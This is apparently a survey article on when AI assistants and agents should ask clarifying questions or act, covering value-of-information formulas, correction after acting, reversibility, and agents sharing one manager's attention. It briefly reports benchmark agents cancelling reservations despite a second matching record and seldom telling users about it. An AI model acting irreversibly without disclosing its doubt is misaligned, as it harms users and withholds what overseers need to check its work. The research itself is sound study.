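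On requests that already contained every detail, the agent still asked 1.08 questions per task and got 28% of its tool calls wrong. Many of its errors therefore did not come from missing information, and better questions would not have prevented them. The simulator may also overstate how useful asking is, because it can always supply the correct detail, while a real user may not know it or may misunderstand the question. The 2026 version, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics, reports the same main results.

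### Which Alex?

Suri and colleagues use EVPI to mean the value of one question's answer, which health economists would call EVSI. This looser use goes back at least to a 2018 paper by Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III on ranking clarification questions. The formula also assigns a value of 1 to the right call and 0 to every other call, so a small mistake counts the same as a disaster.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send something to Alex, and has two contacts with that name, a colleague and a cousin. The assistant considers them equally likely. The message is either a reminder about lunch or a file of salaries, with these values:

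| | Right Alex | Wrong Alex | Not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch reminder | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Salary file | 20 | −80 | 0 |

Sending the lunch reminder to the wrong Alex does little harm, because the user can send it again. A guess is worth 0.6 on average and a reliable answer raises this to 1, so asking is worth 0.4. If asking carries a penalty of 0.5, the assistant should guess. With the salary file, a guess is worth −30, so without an answer the assistant should not send it, which is worth 0. An answer raises the value to 20, a gain far larger than the penalty, so the assistant should ask.

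SAGE-Agent's formula gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in both cases, so the agent would ask both times. To distinguish the two messages, the formula would need to use the value of each outcome instead of the probability of an exact match.

The formula can also put questions in the wrong order. Suppose the tool also needs one of ten notification sounds. The 20 combinations of recipient and sound each have a probability of 5%. Asking which Alex is meant raises the highest probability to 10%, while asking about the sound raises it to 50%. The agent would therefore ask about the sound first, even when the message is a salary file.

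Once the agent knows the sound, asking which Alex raises the probability by 50 points, ten times as much as before. Suri and colleagues offer a proof that later questions have diminishing returns, but the proof wrongly treats this gain in probability as a fall in entropy (uncertainty in bits).

Some missing details don't affect what the agent should do. If both Alexes read the same shared inbox, the assistant can send the reminder there without asking. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general rule for language-model agents. The agent should act if one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, and ask if each preference is feasible but no single action suits them all. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest permitted change. SAGE-Agent would still ask which Alex the user meant, because it counts only an exact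 match as a success.

### Rules that ask until the system is sure

A confidence threshold is simpler than either system because the agent doesn't have to imagine any replies. Dong and colleagues illustrate its weakness with two sample games. In the animal game, their agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed "alpaca" at only 55% confidence. With a 90% threshold, it would have continued to question 17. In the medical game, the 90% threshold led to a wrong diagnosis after nine questions, while their agent continued to question 13 and got it right.

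On average, the priced agent did not consistently save questions when the stakes were low, although the sample games suggest that it does. With GPT-4.1 at a price of 0.05, it asked more questions than the 90% rule about both animals and diseases, and got more of both right. With Gemini, it asked fewer questions than the 90% rule about both, and guessed fewer animals correctly but made more correct diagnoses (50% against 30%).

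A threshold can also depend on the stakes. If a correct answer is worth $R$ and each question subtracts $c$ from the payoff, the expected value of perfect information at confidence $p$ is $R(1-p)$, so the agent can stop once $p$ exceeds $1-c/R$. With $c=0.05$, the threshold is 95% for an animal ($R=1$) and 99.5% for a diagnosis ($R=10$). This rule needs only one probability, but an agent below the threshold keeps asking even when none of the available questions would help.

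The right cut-off for asking the user depends on how a particular model uses the rating scale. Matsnev prompted five models to rate how incomplete a request was, from 0 to 1, separately from their confidence in the next action. The separation matters because a clear task can still be hard, and asking the user won't make it easier. The agent asked for clarification when its incompleteness rating reached the cut-off. In simulated household tasks, half of which lacked a detail, DeepSeek-V3.2 got its best results with a cut-off of 0.75. At that cut-off, GPT-5.1 asked in only 4% of the tasks that lacked a detail, compared with 62% at a cut-off of 0.25.

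*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the system a budget, such as questions on 10% of requests, instead of choosing a cut-off. The system simulates conversations to estimate how uncertain the user's intention is, and asks about the most uncertain requests first. In four of six combinations of model and task, this method was better than other uncertainty measures at finding requests where clarification would help. A budget limits the total burden on users, but it doesn't show whether the last question was worth asking. If the stakes differ between requests, ranking requests by the value of an answer would make better use of the same budget.

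### Setting the price

Both systems penalise questions by an amount that nobody measured. Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty and acknowledge that real mental effort is more complicated. SAGE-Agent penalises only repeats, so its first question about a trivial detail carries no penalty, even if the user is driving.

A developer can also describe in words how burdensome questions are to the user. *LHAW* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different descriptions of the user. When the prompt described someone sitting ready to answer questions, the agent completed 64.9% of the checkpoints in its tasks. When it described a busy executive, the agent completed 56%, but gained more from each question it asked. The descriptions changed the agent's behavior in a sensible direction, but they don't specify how much accuracy it should give up to save a minute of the user's time.

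Clarifying questions can have a downside that neither system accounts for. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied. But those people also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones.

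This can cancel out much of a question's value. Suppose the flight assistant books the wrong flight for 40% of users without asking, and for 20% after one question. If users catch half of the mistakes when the assistant doesn't ask but only a quarter when it does, the share who end up on the wrong flight falls from 20% to 15%. For every 100 users, the question prevents 20 wrong bookings, but only five fewer users take the wrong flight.

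## Acting first and letting the user correct

The language-model agents described so far judge an action's value as if the action ended the conversation, but people often reply to finished work. Someone who asked for a summary of "the budget" and got the wrong one can write "no, the April one", and the assistant learns as much from that correction as it would have from the answer to a question. The assistant can therefore learn from an attempt, as in the off-switch game, except that the correction comes after the action, which someone may have to undo.

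*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, REVOIR, that estimates the value of a user's correction after it acts and compares this with the value of asking first.

### A conversation as a cooperative game

One paper models the conversation as a game in which the user and the assistant share the same payoff but only the user knows the goal. The user starts with a request, such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The assistant can ask a question or act, which here means giving an answer. The payoff is the value of the final result to the user, minus the burden of reading, writing and receiving wrong results. The assistant's action is final in one version of the game, while in the other the user can accept or correct it.

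REVOIR keeps a weighted list of what the user might mean. A language model proposes up to five meanings, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake, and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Each meaning's weight is its score divided by the total. After each reply, the model scores the meanings again and can replace unlikely ones.

Let $b$ be this weighted list, $R(b)$ the expected value of acting on it minus the burden of the action, and $C$ the burden of a message. The value of acting is

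$$V_{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + E\big[R(b') - C(\text{correction})\big],$$

where $b'$ is the list after a correction. The second term counts only the cases in which the user corrects the assistant, and it disappears if the action is final. The value of asking is

$$V_{\text{ask}}(b) = E\big[V_{\text{act}}(b'') - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{answer})\big],$$

where $b''$ is the list after an answer. The averages come from replies that the language model predicts for each possible meaning, as in the agent built by Dong and colleagues. REVOIR asks only if $V_{\text{ask}}$ is higher than $V_{\text{act}}$.

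### A draft and a deletion

Suppose a user has two budget files, one for March and one for April, and the assistant is 70% sure that "the budget" means April. The right result is worth 10. Asking a question subtracts 0.5 for the burden on the user, who answers it correctly.

If the task is to draft a summary, a mistake causes a loss of 1, because the user has to read a few lines, name the other file and wait for a new draft. If the task is to delete the file permanently, a mistake destroys work worth 40, although the assistant can still delete the right file afterwards.

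| Task | Act first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Draft that the user can't correct | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Draft that the user can correct | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Permanent deletion | −2.0 | 9.5 |

The assistant is equally unsure in all three cases, but it should act first only on the correctable draft, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7. In general, if the assistant is right with probability $p$, a mistake costs $k$ to put right and a question costs $c$, acting first is better when

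$$(1-p)\,k < c.$$

Here the limit for $k$ is about 1.7. An assistant can sometimes reduce $k$. If it moves the file to a recycle bin and tells the user, $k$ for restoring the file might also be only 1, and acting first would again be better.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) includes a penalty for undoing a mistake in a similar calculation. After a failed attempt, a robot can carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first ask a person what went wrong. The penalty is 1 for a retry and 3 for a question, and a wrong repair adds 10 for carrying it out, undoing it and starting over. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. With these values, the robot should ask if its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. Under the same formula, the robot should never ask if a wrong repair adds less than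 3.75. If a wrong repair adds 100, the robot should ask unless it is at least 91% sure.

Undoing an action can be harder than it looks. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if there is a full record of that state, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the third condition even if the agent can delete its own copy. Restoring an old version of a shared file can also erase a colleague's later work.

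Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only about half of the ratings stayed the same, and most of the others moved towards less reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much.

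An agent also has to know when a request is ambiguous. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on irreversible tasks, such as cancelling a reservation, in which two records matched the user's description. When the search displayed one record but reported a total of two, 36 earlier agents acted in 54% of runs. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, looked up the second record and never acted. But when the search returned one record and gave no sign of another, the newest models acted in 93% to 100% of runs.

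### Final and correctable answers

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on answering ambiguous questions, a task where mistakes are easy to undo. They used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 questions with several possible meanings. A language model played the user and was given the intended meaning of each question. The same model scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

The table shows the average number of messages per conversation for REVOIR and several other methods with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that values questions by information gain instead of by how much they improve the answer. A threshold method asks questions until its uncertainty about the user's meaning is low enough. ReAct is a common method that prompts a model to write down a thought and then choose an action, here asking or answering. The word budget is the number of words per message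 that the user is willing to read and write without penalty.

| Method | Questions, answer final | Questions, answer correctable | Corrections | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |
| REIGN, smallest word budget | 1.96 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 3.63 |
| REIGN, largest word budget | 9.06 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 10.21 |
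| Threshold | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 11.86 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 5.09 |
| Majority vote of five ReAct samples | 5.28 | 5.88 | 0.58 | 6.47 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 3.28 | 4.14 | 0.83 | 4.97 |

When users could correct the answer, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. REIGN asked about as many as before, or slightly more, and the others asked more. Part of the increase may come from longer conversations, because an assistant whose answer the user rejects gets another chance to ask. But ReAct asked more even though its prompt said it could answer sooner and rely on corrections.

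Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. This is true at six of the seven word budgets they tried, but at the smallest the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24. The total also gives a correction the same weight as a question, although the user has to read a wrong answer before correcting it. At the largest budget, REVOIR asked three fewer questions but led to 1.27 more corrections, so the user was better off only if a correction was less than about 2.4 times as burdensome as a question.

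When users could correct the answer, REVOIR scored 0.56 to 0.57 and ReAct scored 0.57, compared with 0.49 for a model that answered immediately and 0.62 for one that had seen the right answer. REVOIR's main advantage with this small model was therefore that it needed fewer messages. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it also had the highest scores when users could correct the answer.

The test made mistakes look easy to correct. In REVOIR's calculation, a message has no penalty until it exceeds the word budget, and a wrong answer has no penalty beyond the words it takes, so a one-sentence correction usually has no penalty. For an assistant that deleted files, the calculation would need a separate penalty for wrong actions, which the game allows but this experiment did not include.

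### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. The other reasoning models they tested showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they had understood the question.

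More reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In the reservation tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b looked up the second record less than 10% of the time at low reasoning effort and more than 90% of the time at high effort. That model could see a sign of a second record and had a tool for checking it, while a model answering an ambiguous question has to notice the other meanings by itself.

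Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, often answered several possible meanings of a question at once. Asked about Santa, it listed the actors from the film and its remakes. With more than minimal reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The scoring did not penalise length, so it ignored the user's effort in finding the relevant line. For a short factual question, that effort may well be smaller than the effort of answering a clarifying question or correcting a wrong answer.

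### What people checked

Nine people from the university evaluated REVOIR by reading recorded conversations, but no one used it for a task of their own. The readers judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them if they had asked the question, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. In a separate comparison of answers, they preferred the higher-scoring answer in 41 of the 57 cases where they had a preference.

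People disagreed with the simulated user mostly about answers it had rejected. They would have accepted ten of those 18 answers, including six that conflicted with the meaning they were supposed to have in mind. The sample is small, but it suggests that real users would correct the assistant less often than the simulated user did, sometimes because they would not notice a wrong answer.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a less attentive simulated user, who replied to a fifth of the clarification requests with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's results changed little. The experiment did not test users who accept wrong answers.

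### Cooking breakfast for someone else

The second experiment used ADAPT, a text-based simulation in which a household robot prepares breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The user couldn't make corrections, and REVOIR had to ask all its questions before cooking, so the experiment tested how well REVOIR chooses questions, not when it should act first. A language model again played the user, but a program checked how many preferences the finished meal satisfied.

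| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28–29% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned policy (Reflection-DPO) | 43–44% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 51–52% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 50–52% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of user preferences | 56–59% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Robot told all the preferences | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, 13 to 15 percentage points more than the fine-tuned policy, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The 59% figure comes from users whose own preferences were among the examples, so 56% is the better estimate for a new user.

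Choosing better questions explains only part of this lead. The best version of REVOIR used examples and gave each possible preference its own probability. A version that had no examples and compared complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct. The examples also gave REVOIR information about what people in this simulation tend to want, which reduces the need to ask.

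### When the correction doesn't come

In the question-answering test, REVOIR estimated the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely meaning. If that weight was 70%, the estimate was 30%, the same as the chance that the meaning was wrong. This in effect assumes that users correct every such mistake.

In the draft example, suppose the user notices and corrects a wrong draft with probability $d$, and otherwise uses it, losing the full 10. The expected loss from acting first is then

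$$0.3\,\big[d \times 1 + (1-d)\times 10\big].$$

This is less than the burden of a question only if $d$ is above about 93%. If the user misses more than about one wrong draft in 14, the assistant should ask first.

People often miss mistakes that they would need to correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the visible checks. They fixed the fault in only 28 of the 71 tasks with faulty code. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they were confident or very confident that the code met the requirements.

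In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who got an answer without clarifying questions accepted 39% of flawed answers unchanged and named the planted mistake in only 38%. If 38% of wrong drafts led to a useful correction, acting first would lose about 2.0 in the draft example, four times the burden of a question. Many people would probably notice the wrong month more easily than the planted mistakes, but the assistant can't assume that everyone will.

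Clarifying questions raised the share of flawed answers that people accepted unchanged to 52%. The share was 60% when a question had covered the part of the plan with the mistake, and 43% otherwise. REVOIR's value of asking includes the corrections people may make after the system acts, so that value will be too high if it ignores that questions make people less likely to correct mistakes.

Some users notice a mistake and accept it anyway. In the same experiment, people kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the mistake. An assistant that treats silence as approval would learn the wrong preference in those cases.

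Correcting a system can also take much more effort than answering its question. The programmers who fixed a hidden fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices making charts with ChatGPT, reports that attempts to repair visible problems often failed, and one participant's small adjustment ruined the whole chart. The correction may also be wrong, a possibility that research on correcting robots usually leaves out, according to *Knowing When to Yield* (2026).

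An assistant can make a correction more likely by stating its assumption, for example "I summarised the April budget, but there is also one for March." Zhao and colleagues allow an agent to act when it is unsure if it tells the user about its doubt while the user can still undo the action. When they gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo the action, those that had previously held back acted more often. But 12 agents acted even though there was a second record, and 11 of them told the user about that record in at most half of the runs where they did so.

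Telling the user what the agent assumed may not be enough, because the user still has to judge whether the assumption is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

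## Several agents sharing one person's attention

The systems described so far assign a fixed penalty to each question, which is reasonable when one assistant serves one user. When a person supervises several agents, answering one keeps the others waiting, so the right penalty for a question depends on which other questions are in the queue.

Most people don't work this way yet. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports how many agents people ran at once in Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other work, during one week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time. Among OpenAI staff, who have unlimited use of the tool, nearly 29% ran five or more at once at some point.

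In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) work out when each agent should ask and whose question the person should answer first.

### Searching the records

In their main example, a manager has several purchasing agents. Each handles one purchase and lacks one detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The detail may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the detail, such as adding up a supplier's costs. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits. If it finds the detail first, it withdraws the question. In each period, the manager is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question.

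The model separates costs that earlier systems combined into one number. An unfinished task costs $w$ per period of delay, and a search costs $c$. A question costs $\kappa$ for interrupting the manager, plus $\eta$ for the manager's time if they answer it.

Let $p$ be the probability that the detail is in the records, and $\alpha$ the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

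$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

Each failure is evidence that the detail isn't there, so $q(k)$ falls. The table uses $p$ = 0.6 and $\alpha$ = 0.5.

| Failed searches | Chance that the detail is in the records | Chance that the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 9% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 4% | 2.2% |

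### Two thresholds for a single agent

Wang and colleagues prove that, for one agent that has finished all its other work, the best policy depends only on how many searches have failed. One threshold determines when the agent should ask, and another determines when it should stop searching after it has asked.

After asking, the agent should search whenever the manager is unavailable, as long as

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

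A successful search saves the manager's answering time and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. Suppose $w$ and $\eta$ are 1, $a$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.1. Success then saves 1 + 2 = 3, so a search is worthwhile if its chance of succeeding is above 0.1/3, or about 3.3%. According to the table, the agent should give up after five failures.

When the agent should ask depends on $\kappa$, the burden of interrupting the manager. If $\kappa$ is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If $\kappa$ is 3, it should ask after one failed search, and if $\kappa$ is 8, after three. If $\kappa$ is 60, it should ask after six. That is one more search than it would make after asking, because a success before asking avoids the interruption.

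### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less need to ask, since it can keep busy. But it can be better off asking sooner. Suppose one search always settles whether the detail is in the records, the chance that it is there is 50%, and $\kappa$ is 1. With the other costs as before, the expected total costs are:

| | Search first | Ask first |
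|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

With no other work, searching first adds 1.1 for the search and one period of delay. Half the time the search fails and the agent has to ask, which adds 1 for the interruption, 1 for the answer and 2 for the average wait. The average total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1.

If the agent has other work left, it can do that work while the manager answers, but searching takes up a period the agent could have spent working. Asking first is therefore slightly better than searching first, and it raises the chance that the manager will have to answer, from 50% to 75%.

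This depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If it had to stop searching once it had asked, searching first would be better. Withdrawal improves the overall result in this example, even though it gives the manager more questions to answer. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention. Wang and colleagues found that when agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of other work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

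### Why a ranking of questions fails

A simple way to manage the queue is to give each question a score based on its own task, such as the task's urgency, and have the manager answer the highest-scoring question first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal. Their counterexample has a manager who is always available and three tasks with no other work left.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the detail |
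|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

A search costs 0.01, and an answered question costs 0.10 in total. The next table shows the expected cost of answering A or B first and then making the best choices.

| Tasks | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only two tasks, the manager should answer A, which is more urgent, while B's agent searches. When C is added, the manager should answer B first. If the manager answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and B and C will then both need the manager. If the manager answers B first, A's agent has a 75% chance of finding its own answer, which leaves the manager free for C. A score computed from each task alone would rank A and B the same way in both cases, because neither task has changed.

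### Pricing the delay between two tasks

The exact solution requires considering every combination of states the tasks could be in, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which solves the problem exactly only for single tasks and pairs. If $V_i$ is the lowest expected cost of task $i$ with a manager of its own, and $V_{ij}$ that of two tasks sharing a manager, the price of sharing is

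$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j.$$

In the example, A alone costs 4.1 and B alone costs 1.1. Together they cost 6.1, so sharing the person's attention adds 0.9. The policy estimates the cost of all the tasks by adding their separate costs and the extra cost of sharing for every pair. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. With all three tasks, it correctly answers B first, because any answer leaves at most two tasks unresolved, and the estimate is exact for two tasks.

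When neither of two tasks has any work left and only the manager can supply the details, the price is the lower delay cost multiplied by the average wait. For example, if the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the manager is available half the time, the average wait is 2 and the price is 1 × 2 = 2.

The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their detail. If no search can succeed any more, the policy's loss is at most twice the minimum possible. Wang and colleagues have no general guarantee for cases where searches can still succeed. Their bound for a particular case takes about as much computation as finding the exact solution.

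Prices for pairs can also fail to reflect a shortage of the manager's time that appears only with three or more tasks. If every agent has plenty of work left and the manager is always available, the manager can answer any two questions before either agent needs the answer, so every price is zero. But with ten agents, the manager may not be able to answer all the questions in time. Under the policy, the manager therefore answers a question now when answering now and later look equally good. In the tests, waiting in these ties instead raised the policy's largest excess over the optimal cost from 1.87% to 15.2%.

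### Tests on synthetic cases

Wang and colleagues compared the policy with the exact solution in 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks. They also tested three simple rules and a version of the policy that sets every price of sharing to zero.

| Policy | Average excess over optimal cost | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | – |
| Same policy with prices set to zero | 1.24% | 1.1% |
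| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18% to 31% come mostly from choosing sensibly between searching, working and asking for each task. Accounting for the delay between tasks adds only 1.1% on average in these small cases, but it matters more as the queue grows. In simulations with 48 tasks, it saved 12.1%, and each decision took 44 milliseconds on a personal computer.

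The synthetic cases follow the model's own assumptions, so these results show how well the policy solves the model but don't test how well the model describes an office. In a second test, language-model agents running on gpt-6.1-sol carried out purchasing tasks, with a script playing the manager. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver within an unstated time limit. A search returned six documents, which contained the real limit only if the search succeeded.

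The pairwise policy had or tied for the lowest average cost in all four settings. Taking account of the other agents made the most difference when the manager was available only a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5. In that setting, the policy's average cost was 11.2% lower than that of the version without prices, which never searched. For an agent with no work left, a search had a 24% chance of saving 0.5 in answering time and four periods of waiting, so it was worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than the 1.5 it cost. If a second agent was also waiting, a successful search also brought that agent's answer forward by four periods on average, so the search was worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, more than it cost.

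The 11.2% saving is an imprecise estimate because it varied widely across the ten sets of tasks in each setting, although the model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%. Pricing made no difference when the manager was always available and searching was expensive, because the best plan was to ask every question.

### What the model assumes away

In the model, every answer and every detail an agent finds is correct. The agents in the purchasing test recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 unsuccessful ones, but the documents made this possible. In the reservation tests by Zhao and colleagues, even the newest models usually acted on one matching record when nothing hinted at a second. A hurried manager can also give a wrong answer.

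Each task lacks exactly one detail, and the agent can't guess it and let the manager correct the result later. For a draft that is easy to fix, acting first may be better than searching or asking. The manager also answers one question at a time and is available at random, while real people often handle several requests in one sitting. An agent that expects such a session should have its questions ready by the time the session starts.

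The model also assumes that the controller knows the probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested moderate errors, such as halving $p$ or misjudging the manager's availability by 0.2. The policy's average excess over the optimal cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the excess reached 10.3% in the worst case. When the controller underestimated the manager's availability, the version without prices did better than the pairwise policy, because the pairwise policy was avoiding a queue that was shorter than estimated.

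### What interruptions and waiting cost in practice

The researchers chose the numbers that represent the burden of asking in these tests. Workplace evidence gives some idea of what that burden depends on. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. It concludes that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds from the same study that waiting for a person took up 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's model.

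This figure doesn't measure how much harm the waiting does. Some of the agents may have finished and been waiting for a new task. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In the model, waiting does much harm only if the delay cost $w$ is high.

Agents may also be bad at signalling how urgent their requests are. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. The employee can't make up for this by reading everything, because a week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications and 424 hours in engineering and research. Some employees have set up another agent to sort the requests, which is the role of the central controller in the model. That agent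 would still need reliable information about urgency.

The burden of an interruption probably depends on when it comes. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about the waits, often a few minutes long, while an agent works. Eleven said they switched to other work while waiting, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media. Switching away split their attention and made them lose track of what the agent was doing. A question is therefore probably less of a burden while the person is still watching than a minute later, when they have started something else, and a fixed $\kappa$ does not account for this difference.

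People also create some of the competition for their own attention. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents at once, most often three. The developers commonly started another agent to fill the time while they waited for the first, and then sometimes missed that an agent had stalled or needed an answer.

Long and colleagues built a tool that helps developers divide up the work, keeps a log of each agent and displays which agents need attention. In a test with 16 developers, it raised the rate at which they completed short coding tasks by 63%, and the most agents they supervised at once rose by one on average. They reported switching between tasks less, but didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The test compared working with the whole tool to working without it, so it doesn't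 show how much of the gain came from displaying which agents needed attention.

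## What current assistants ask, and whether it matters to the task

Most assistants have to work out which details they lack, unlike the purchasing agents that Wang and colleagues tested, which started with that information. A detail that sounds important may also make no difference to the task. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models ask about the facts that do make a difference.

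### Marking the facts that change a plan

The Ask2Decide benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and blending ingredients for sweets. A language model gets a short request and the organisation's records. A person or another language model plays the operator, who knows four to eight facts that are missing from the records or recorded incorrectly. The model can question the operator, run an optimisation solver and submit a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the model can revise it up to twice.

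In one task, the model plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. The two deadlines seem equally important, but only the one for vehicle 1 affects the best plan. Tang and colleagues call a fact like vehicle 2's deadline a twin, because it resembles a fact that matters but doesn't affect the best plan. The benchmark has 131 facts that matter once the others are known, and 95 twins.

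A solver decides which facts matter. If $\theta$ is the problem without a fact $h$ and $\theta_h$ is the problem with it, the regret of not knowing $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\}.$$

The loss $\ell$ is 1 if plan $x$ can't be carried out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1. The regret is therefore the loss the safest plan could still incur if the model lacks the information to determine whether $h$ is true. It is zero when the same plan is best whether or not $h$ is true.

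A fact can greatly affect the result without being worth asking about. In the sweets task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret is zero. The true price of maltose lowers the best possible profit from $5,110 to $2,800 and changes the best blend, but the regret is only 0.093.

The regret also depends on what other information the model has. If it has only the records, the regret from missing vehicle 1's early return is 0.353. This falls to 0.007 when the model has all the other facts. The regret from missing a 25-minute limit on each ride is zero when the model has only the records and 0.141 when it has all the other facts, so the limit is another example of unknowns that matter only together.

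These labels measure the value of a fact, which differs slightly from the value of asking about it. Vehicle 2's deadline is irrelevant because it happens to be 10:40, but an earlier deadline might have changed the plan. Even an ideal planner would therefore ask about some twins. But it could first use the solver to check how early the deadline would have to be to change the plan, and skip the question if a deadline that early were unlikely.

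### What four models found out

Tang and colleagues tested four models, with a language model as the operator. The table shows the average loss of the first plan when the model had to ask for the missing facts and when it got them all at the start. The last two columns show how many of those facts the model learned before submitting that plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan can't be carried out | Loss when asking | Loss with all facts | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
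|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

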